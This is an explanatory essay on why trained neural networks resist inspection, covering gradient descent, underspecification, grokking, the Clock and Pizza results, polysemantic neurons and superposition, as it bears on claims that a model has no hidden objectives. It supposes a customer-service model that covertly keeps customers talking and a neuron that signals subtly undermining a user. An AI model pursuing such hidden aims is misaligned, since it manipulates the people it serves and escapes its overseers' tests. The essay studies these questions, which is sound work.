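# Why trained neural networks are hard to inspect, and what that means for claims about their hidden objectives

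## How training produces a working network that nobody wrote

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. People write the rest of the program, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights, adjusting them until the network does well on a large set of examples. Neural networks now translate, write software and hold conversations, and the companies that make them cannot explain in any detail how the networks do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the problem, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. The gap makes it hard to say what such a system is aiming at, or to promise that it aims only at what its users ask for.

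### Weights, activations and layers

A network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. A picture goes in as the brightness of each pixel, and text goes in as numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The network has layers of small units, called neurons, between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum.

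Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 5, with weights of 0.5 and −1. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives 1 − 5 = −4. A common rule turns any negative sum into zero, so the neuron's output is 0. If the second number were 0.5 instead of 5, the sum would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the rule would leave it unchanged. The neuron's output is called its activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over.

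The next layer takes these activations as its inputs, and so on to the last layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how the first layers of an image network might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Where this division of labour appears, it develops during training without a programmer assigning a task to each layer.

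### One step of gradient descent

Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the outputs it is being trained to produce. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, and a model with one weight is enough to show how it works.

A model might predict the price of a piece of cloth by multiplying its length in metres by a weight, *w*. Its only training example is a 2-metre piece that costs £6. The weight starts at an arbitrary value, say 1, so the first prediction is £2, which is £4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16.

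Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to decide whether to raise or lower *w*, and by how much. The loss is (2*w* − 6)², and by calculus its slope is 4 × (2*w* − 6), which is −16 when *w* is 1. A negative slope means that raising *w* lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction opposite to the slope, by the slope's size multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The guess is now £3.60 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After ten steps *w* is about 2.99, close to 3, where the loss is zero.

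A real network goes through the same step with all its weights at once. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write it as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of weights after *t* steps, η is the learning rate, L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The starting values are random. A weight moves only because a small change in it would reduce the loss, and nothing in the formula specifies what the weight is for.

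In the cloth example, we can read the finished weight, 3, as the price per metre because somebody decided beforehand that price should be a number times length. In a large network, nobody decides what each individual weight should represent.

### Making a language model

A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, is first pre-trained to predict the next word in snippets of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the duration at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

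The resulting model is good at continuing text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, the developers' procedure scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. The developers choose the training texts and how outputs are scored, but they do not specify the computation that turns a question into an answer.

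### The missing source code

Unlike trained networks, ordinary software is written by programmers. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Dario Amodei, 2025) gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function there. Someone puzzled by the function can look up the code responsible and may be able to ask the programmer what it was for.

*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares training a neural network with writing ordinary software. A software engineer writes source code from a design document, and a compiler turns that code into a binary, the machine instructions that run. Training goes straight from an objective to the weights, which are the counterpart of the binary, with no source code in between. The designers write the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections),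 collect the data and define the loss, and training then searches for the weights.

Training can also produce abilities that nobody asked for. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers, which its builders adjust until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes. They then discover that it can also drive. They know exactly what they trained it to do, but not why it learned to drive or which cogs steer it. Similarly, language models are first trained to predict words, but they become sensitive to grammar and to what a character in a story knows.

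### Grown more than built

People in the field often compare training a network to gardening. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built" and credits the comparison to his co-founder Chris Olah. Olah gives a fuller version in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where the architecture is a scaffold, the objective is the light, and the network grows along the scaffold towards the light. By March 2025, TIME was using the word "grown" to explain AI to general readers.

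The comparison with gardening accurately describes what a developer controls. A developer chooses the architecture, data and training algorithm but does not set each weight, just as a gardener chooses the species, soil and trellis but does not decide where each leaf grows. The comparison also shows how people can make something without understanding it, since they grew tomatoes long before plant biology existed.

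The comparison with growing a plant is looser in other respects. Developers have the equations of training, whereas gardeners have no such equations for growth. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, and that deep learning experiments are unusually easy to repeat. Unlike a plant, a language model is static once trained. Newport makes this point in *When it Comes to AI* to dispute a description of language models as something like a baby running little experiments on the world. The weights change again only if developers train the model again.

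Trott's reservation is instead that the comparison leaves out what people fail to understand and why. He prefers to say plainly that engineers know what they trained the model to do and how they trained it, but not always why it ends up doing other things or how it does them.

Saying that a network was grown means that nobody designed its workings, but it doesn't tell us what those workings are or whether they include hidden goals. Olah himself speaks of "this almost biological entity or organism". Taken loosely, this image suggests that a trained network must want something, because we readily describe plants and animals as having ends of their own. Gradient descent neither supports that inference nor rules it out.

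### Why full access is not understanding

Developers have the complete file of a network's weights, but one obstacle to inspecting it is its size. A person reading one weight per second, without sleep, would need over 31,000 years to get through a trillion weights.

A computer can read the weights far faster than a person can, but that would not help much, because a single weight has no meaning of its own. If a weight of 0.37 connects a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next, the second neuron receives 0.37 times the first neuron's activation. The effect of this depends on what makes the two neurons active, which depends on all the weights before them.

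Olah's talk gives an example from a network that recognises images. A small grid of weights looks meaningless until you know that it connects a neuron that responds to a dog's head facing right to one that responds to a dog's head with a neck. The pattern then makes sense, because the first neuron excites the second when the head is on the correct side of the body. Olah concludes that weights are full of structure for anyone who knows what they connect. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it much harder to know what a weight connects.

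Trott seems right that researchers still can't say which components of a particular network produce which of its behaviours. They know in general what each kind of component does, and they can give the exact arithmetic for any input. Trott was responding to a manuscript reviewer who objected that researchers already know, more or less, how transformers (the architecture behind most language models) work.

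Reverse-engineering a network is hard but not hopeless. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since everything in a network can be measured. Olah guessed in 2023 that any interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a very large operating system, but added that nobody thinks cells are impossible to understand just because biology is hard.

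### Competence, prediction and explanation

Someone who has watched a network translate a thousand sentences correctly knows that it performs well, but she may not know how well it will translate a contract full of dialect words. Even if she could predict that, she might not know why it translates as it does.

Good performance on known tests is a weak guide to performance elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes language models that researchers fine-tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

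Successful prediction doesn't require a correct explanation. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for a thousand years with epicycles, circles that ride on other circles, though the planets do not move that way. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares this with a transformer trained on simulated orbits, which predicted the planets' movements without learning the laws that govern them. Someone who saw only the predictions could easily have thought it had learned those laws.

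Simple empirical laws can capture a network's overall performance on new data without any knowledge of its inner workings, as Simon and colleagues point out. But these laws describe averages over many inputs, so they are of little use for predicting whether a network will do something harmful on one rare input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without an understanding of the internals. This is too strong as a general statement, but it is much more plausible for rare harmful behaviour.

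An explanation of how networks behave in general may not explain what a particular network does. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many people regard deep learning as "alchemy" because it lacks adequate explanations, but adds that statistical learning theory, for instance, helps to explain why networks generalise better as they train on more data. That theory does not explain why one network gave a customer a particular answer.

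### Testing and inspection

There are two ways to gather evidence about a trained network. Testing means choosing inputs and judging the network by its outputs. Inspection means examining its weights and activations, and sometimes altering them to see what changes.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a model and analyse its outputs, which is what testing requires. It defines white-box access as access to the weights, activations and gradients, together with the ability to fine-tune the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigations after something has gone wrong, uses white-box access more broadly to include the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. It places a company that deploys somebody else's model, and has the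 logs and prompts but not the weights, between white-box and black-box access.

White-box investigations are typically done by the model's owner, while an outside regulator typically starts with inputs and outputs. So when a model's weights are not public, inspection usually depends on the cooperation of the company under scrutiny.

### The claim that a system has no goals beyond its instructions

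A company might say that its customer-service model has no goals beyond its instructions. If the model were ordinary software, the programmers could use the source code to show that every function serves the stated purpose. The developers of a network can show their instructions, training data and loss function. These are evidence, perhaps good evidence, of what the developers intended, but they don't record what training produced.

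Imagine two models instructed to help customers. In the first, the computation that produces the answers only serves that instruction. In the second, it favours whatever keeps customers talking, and the model gives helpful answers because they usually have that effect. The two models produce the same text on almost every question. They differ only when a short, honest reply would end the conversation, so a tester who never tries such a case will give them the same score. The second model has a hidden objective, meaning an aim that steers its behaviour but that its instructions do not contain and ordinary testing does not reveal.

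The two models differ in why they answer as they do, so the claim needs an explanation as well as a good record. Amodei compares testing for deceit to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is plainly unreliable. Inspection is also difficult, because one cannot look up an aim in a file of weights. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that goals in AI systems "cannot be inspected directly", and that behaviour is only sometimes consistent with coherent principles. What it would take for a network to have an objective is a separate question.

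The same ignorance counts against confident claims in the other direction. A critic might see a model drag out a conversation and conclude that it is trying to hold the customer's attention. This also infers the cause from the output alone. Wordiness learned from the training text could produce the same transcript.

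## Why good test results do not show how a network works

Gradient descent lowers a loss that depends only on a network's outputs for its training inputs. Two networks that give the same outputs for all of those inputs therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. A test score also depends only on outputs, but for a different set of inputs. Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when more than one theory fits all of the evidence. Similarly, a network's behaviour on a set of inputs underdetermines its mechanism, the computation that produces the behaviour.

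### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are only four possible pairs of inputs, so a network can train on all of them.

Two very small networks get all four right. Each has two hidden neurons, which sit between the input and the output. The rule that turns negative sums into zero is usually called ReLU.

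Network A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Network B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Exclusive-or | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2 · 0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 · 0 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 2 · 0 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 − 2 · 1 = 0 |
| (2, 0) | no answer | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 · 1 = 0 |

Network A computes the distance between its two input numbers. Network B adds them and subtracts twice the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Both have zero loss on the four training pairs, but on (2, 0) A gives 2 and B gives 0. On (0.5, 0.5), which lies between the training pairs, A gives 0 and B gives 1. Neither output is wrong, because exclusive-or is defined only for the four training pairs.

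Further training on the same four examples would not change either network. With a squared-error loss, the slope for each weight is proportional to the errors, and here every error is zero.

### What settles the choice

The solution a training run reaches depends partly on where it starts. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and its only training example has inputs of 1 and 1 and a target of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 will fit. Because both inputs are 1, the slope of the error is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount. It reaches weights of 1 and 1 if it starts from 0 and 0, but 4 and −2 if it starts from 3 and −3. Both models fit the training example perfectly, but on inputs of 1 and 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 4.

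Starting from zero predictably gave the smaller weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the same thing happens in a simple network where training sets only the last layer. If that layer's weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

Developers often add a bias of their own, called regularisation. A common form is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 6 for network A and 9 for network B (leaving out the constant −1), so it favours A. Researchers often describe the overall effect of such biases as a preference for simple functions. But a network with small weights need not compute the function the developer had in mind.

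### Reordering the neurons

Swapping the two hidden neurons of network A, along with the weights attached to them, does not change the output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of *n* hidden neurons has *n*! possible orders (*n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). That is 6 orders for three neurons, 3,628,800 for ten, and a number with 1,167 digits for 512.

All these versions work in the same way, so reordering the neurons creates no doubt about the mechanism, but it does make networks hard to compare. The seventeenth neuron in one network need not correspond to the seventeenth in another, and two files of weights can look unrelated even when the networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Before comparing networks, researchers must match the neurons by what each responds to.

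### How a network learned to add

Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition with 113 as the fixed number. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

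The network quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who followed only the training accuracy would have seen no change, although a general method had replaced memorisation inside the network.

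Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights and activations. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For each candidate answer *c*, the network then computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. This is 1, the highest possible value, when *c* is correct. With only one circle, some wrong answer would score about 0.998. The network uses five circles, which run through the numbers at different rates, so a different wrong answer comes close on each. Adding the five scores leaves the correct answer clearly ahead.

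Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies. Performance dropped to chance when they removed the five that correspond to these circles, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites the result as a case where a network solved a familiar problem with a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

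### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on modular addition do not all use the same method. They trained transformers on addition in which totals return to 0 on reaching 59. One transformer had ordinary attention, the component that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the result. In another, they fixed attention so that both numbers always contributed equally. Both networks got every answer right.

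Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary network added angles, as Nanda's did, and they named this method the Clock. The network with fixed attention instead seemed to average the two points on the circle and read the answer from the direction of their midpoint. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies towards 2. They called this method the Pizza because it divides the inside of the circle into slices.

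The Pizza method has a weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 and the midpoint between 2 and 8 are both at the centre, though the sums differ. This should make the network less confident when its two inputs are nearly opposite, and Zhong and colleagues found that pattern in its output scores. When they isolated one circle at a time, a formula for the Pizza method explained about 99% of the variation in those scores, while a formula for the Clock method explained about 75%.

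The two networks had different architectures, so they were not the product of identical training runs. Still, the comparison shows how little correct answers reveal about how a network works. The task has only 3,481 possible questions, but a tester who asked all of them and marked the answers right or wrong could not tell the two networks apart. The Clock and Pizza also don't account for every network. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles at all. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

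In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disputed this contrast. They argued that transformers and simpler networks all follow one general strategy, and that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying it out. In this strategy, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one the groups share. Remainders can identify a number in a similar way. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

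In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong's example networks and found that the supposed Clock arranged its inputs in the same flat disc as the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with either kind of attention. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They found a different shape, a torus, in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, though they regard the disc as a flattened version of the torus.

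The newer work is based on many more networks, and it makes it considerably more plausible that networks trained on this task share a common solution. But if it is right, capable researchers who could inspect every weight misdescribed a network that adds numbers below 59. Evidently, more than one explanation can seem to fit the same small network, and its test score of 100% did not help researchers choose between them.

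### A hundred copies of BERT

Networks have far more room to behave differently on language than on modular addition, where each question has one right answer and a tester can ask all of them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the same data. Every copy began with the same pre-trained weights. The only differences between runs were the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

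The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On a standard test of 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a stress test, a set of inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. Some inputs tested whether the copies recognized that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On these inputs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. The results are consistent with a shortcut that treats one sentence as following from another whenever it reuses the same words. This shortcut only slightly lowers the score on the standard test.

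McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that training could equally well reach, so which one a copy ends up in is essentially arbitrary. Later work supports the idea that the copies had settled in different places. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that researchers who compared the weights of the 100 copies found the better and worse performers in two separate regions of low loss, a difference the standard test had not detected.

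Some differences between training runs come mostly from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of each of two sizes of BERT on another task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of similar test examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its differences were nearly all real. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide for the choice of examples to explain.

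### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

The same problem arises outside neural networks, as their example of an epidemic shows. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose each infected person infects 1.3 others a day and stays infectious for one day on average. The growth rate is 1.3 − 1 = 0.3 per day. If each person instead infects 0.4 others a day and stays infectious for ten days on average, the growth rate is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 again. The early data can't distinguish these two epidemics, but in the standard model about 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 40% at the peak of the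 second.

Underspecification differs from the familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training pictures, so we would expect any well-trained model to use them. An underspecified training procedure, by contrast, can produce models with different faults.

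D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

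Models for medical use showed similar differences. Two models that looked for diabetic eye disease were equally well calibrated on pictures from the four camera types in the training data, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies of disease equally well. On pictures from a fifth type, the two models' calibration differed markedly. A clinic with that type of camera could not have learned this from the standard test results.

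D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On one task, judging how similar two sentences were, the resulting models all did about equally well. But they varied widely in how closely their associations between professions and gender matched American employment figures, with a correlation of 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others.

These experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. They show that models with equal scores can differ greatly, but not how large the differences are in the systems people use today. Measuring that directly would require training a large language model many times, which would be extremely expensive.

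### How far training narrows the options

The biases of training limit what a network learns, even where the training data allows many answers. They had a large effect in Nanda's experiment, where the training set omitted nearly 9,000 pairs of numbers. A network could have given any of 113 answers to each of these pairs without making a mistake in training. Yet every training run with weight decay arrived at addition, while the networks trained without regularisation only memorised the training examples. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) investigates why the same circular features appear so reliably from random starting weights. It attributes this to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which parts of the network that happen to start out well placed come to dominate.

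Evidence also suggests that large language models develop some similar neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same text of about 10 million word-pieces through pairs of independently trained models with up to 30 billion weights. They counted two neurons, one from each model, as shared if each was the other's closest match in activity. Trained models had many such pairs and untrained models had very few, so the similarity comes from learning.

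But Dravid and colleagues estimate that a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many shared ones, so the proportion of shared neurons falls by half or more. The unmatched neurons need not belong to different mechanisms, because two networks may hold the same information and mix it differently across their neurons. Still, showing that networks converge on some features is far from showing that they converge on everything that affects behaviour.

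Even when copies of a network agree, they may not have learned what their developers wanted. McCoy's stress test included passive sentences such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", which does not imply that the student stopped the doctor. All 100 copies of BERT nearly always answered that such implications held, with accuracies between 0% and 4% on these sentences.

Broad testing catches many of these problems. McCoy and colleagues exposed the word-overlap shortcut by testing alone, and D'Amour and colleagues needed only a new type of camera to reveal differences between their eye-disease models. In both cases, though, the researchers had some idea of what might go wrong. McCoy and colleagues tested for the word-overlap shortcut because earlier work had suggested that models might take it. Such tests are much less likely to find a difference that nobody has thought of, including one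 between two aims that lead to the same actions throughout training and to different actions only afterwards.

Success on one version of a task may not carry over to another. Quanta Magazine reports that language models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary to the researchers studying them. In modular addition, a tester could address this by asking all 3,481 questions. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 word-pieces, so even a very large test covers almost none of them.

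## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

Tests cover so few of the prompts a language model might receive that an investigator who wants to know its objective has good reason to look inside. The obvious place to start is the single neuron. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could run many inputs through the network, note which ones activated each neuron, and list what each neuron meant. Anyone worried about a customer-service model could then search the list for something like "keeps the customer talking".

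### A neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied the neurons of InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. Some neurons had a clear meaning, such as a curve. But one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings.

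Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron more strictly. Two distinct concepts must each strongly activate the neuron, and changing its activation must alter the network's behaviour on both. The second condition matters because a neuron could become active for cars without any later layer using that activation.

Other image networks have similar neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions two from ResNet50. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clocks and combination locks both have round, numbered dials, but the birds don't fit that pattern.

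Polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated concepts, would make an index of neuron meanings unreliable. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that might stand for "giraffe" or for "this user is an idiot, and I should subtly undermine him". If it stands for both, an investigator would learn very little from seeing it activate.

### Five features in two dimensions

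One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that networks benefit from representing many more concepts than they have neurons. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A layer has one dimension for each neuron, and a direction is a fixed pattern of activations across them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of an imaginary AI that stores "cat" as activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35 in three neurons.

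Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), with a network small enough to draw. It receives five numbers, one per feature, squeezes them into two, and then tries to reproduce the original five. The whole computation is

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of five numbers, and W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns. Multiplying x by W gives the two numbers in the middle. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying by it turns the two numbers back into five. The network then adds five constants, b, and applies ReLU.

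One can draw each column of W as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Arrows at right angles do not interfere with each other, but five arrows on a flat sheet cannot all be at right angles. When the features were rare, training spread the arrows evenly, so their tips formed a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are then 72° apart, and other pairs are 144° apart. If the arrows have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle, 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs.

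Suppose the features are dog, apple, heart, chair and river, in that order around the pentagon, and each is either present (1) or absent (0). If only dog is present, WᵀWx gives 1 for dog, 0.31 for its neighbours apple and river, and −0.81 for heart and chair. ReLU removes the negative numbers. Setting each constant in b to −0.31 also removes the false signals for apple and river, but it lowers dog to 0.69. Lengthening the arrows by a fifth and changing b to −0.45 brings dog back to 1 and keeps the other four at zero. The same weights work for any of the five features on its own. They fail when two occur together:

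| Features present | Dog | Apple | Heart | Chair | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and apple | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and heart | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, dog and heart cancel out, and the output contains a faint apple even though no apple was present. Astral Codex Ten warns of this confusion.

Overlap reduces error only when features are rare, because the network confuses features when they occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in a thousand. The pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is then about 0.0013. A network that reserved its two middle numbers for two features and ignored the other three would have an error of about 0.03, more than twenty times as large. But if each feature is present half the time,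 two or more occur together in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon's error rises to about 1.5, twice the error of keeping two features and guessing 0.5 for the rest.

The two middle numbers are also hard to read. If dog's arrow points along the first axis, the first number rises for dog, rises a little for apple and river, and falls for heart and chair. Someone looking at that number alone would see it respond to all five features.

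### Room for many directions

Real networks have thousands of dimensions in each layer. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, but if a small overlap between directions, up to some limit ε, does no harm, the number of usable directions grows very quickly with *d*.

A simple way to make a direction is to toss a coin for each dimension and write down 1/√*d* for heads and −1/√*d* for tails. The overlap between two such directions is the average of *d* numbers that are each 1 or −1 at random, and these mostly cancel out. By a standard inequality, the probability that the overlap is larger than ε, positive or negative, is at most 2e^(−*d*ε²/2). A set of *N* directions contains fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair breaks the limit is less than *N*²e^(−*d*ε²/2). If that is no more than 1, some set of *N* directions must keep within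 the limit. There is therefore room for at least

N = e^(dε²/4)

directions. With a limit of 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, and about 485 million in 2,000. Doubling the dimensions squares the number.

The formula doesn't account for how many features are active at once. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If ten other features are active, their overlaps add a random error of about 0.1 to the reading of any one feature. If 1,000 are active, the error is about 1, as large as the signal. A network could therefore store a huge number of features this way but use only a few of them on any one input.

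### Mixed neurons without superposition

If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Neuroscientists were discussing such neurons in brains in the 1960s, long before anyone proposed superposition in language models.

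Two neurons can represent two features, cat as the pattern (0.71, 0.71) and car as (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so later layers can separate cats from cars perfectly, and there are as many neurons as features. Yet the first neuron responds equally to both. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to unrelated features, to the freedom to describe the same point in different coordinates. An activation function such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, encourages training to align features with neurons but does not guarantee that they align.

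Barez and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. They add that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, can find readable features where there is no superposition. They therefore treat superposition in large language models as an unproven hypothesis.

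In a passage quoted in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Elhage and colleagues say that the best validation of their toy model is whether its predictions fit what researchers observe about polysemantic neurons. That is a reasonable test, but it means that if the classic examples of polysemantic neurons turn out to have another cause, the superposition hypothesis loses much of its original support.

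### Labelling neurons by machine

Nobody can study hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages of text marked with one neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 the label without the activations and had it predict how active the neuron would be on each word-piece. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a label that gave perfect predictions would score 1.

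They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. Only about 5,200 of the neurons, or 1.7%, had labels that scored above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 means the label accounts for about half the variation in the neuron's activity.

The low figure reflects both the neurons and the labelling method. Many people took it as a sign that neurons have no clear meaning, but a label can also score badly because GPT-4 missed the pattern or described it too vaguely to predict the activations.

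Later methods allow for neurons with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that most activate a neuron as a mixture, divides them into groups, and explains each group separately. A neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars therefore doesn't need one label for both. But a method that can split a neuron's meaning may also split a single meaning that it has failed to identify.

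### A second look at the cats and cars

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which disputes the conclusion that he and others had drawn from the cat-and-car neuron. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. In February, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, partly to build the next version of its main product, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). The company gains if customers believe that networks are readable, but Cammarata is also criticising evidence that his own earlier papers made famous.

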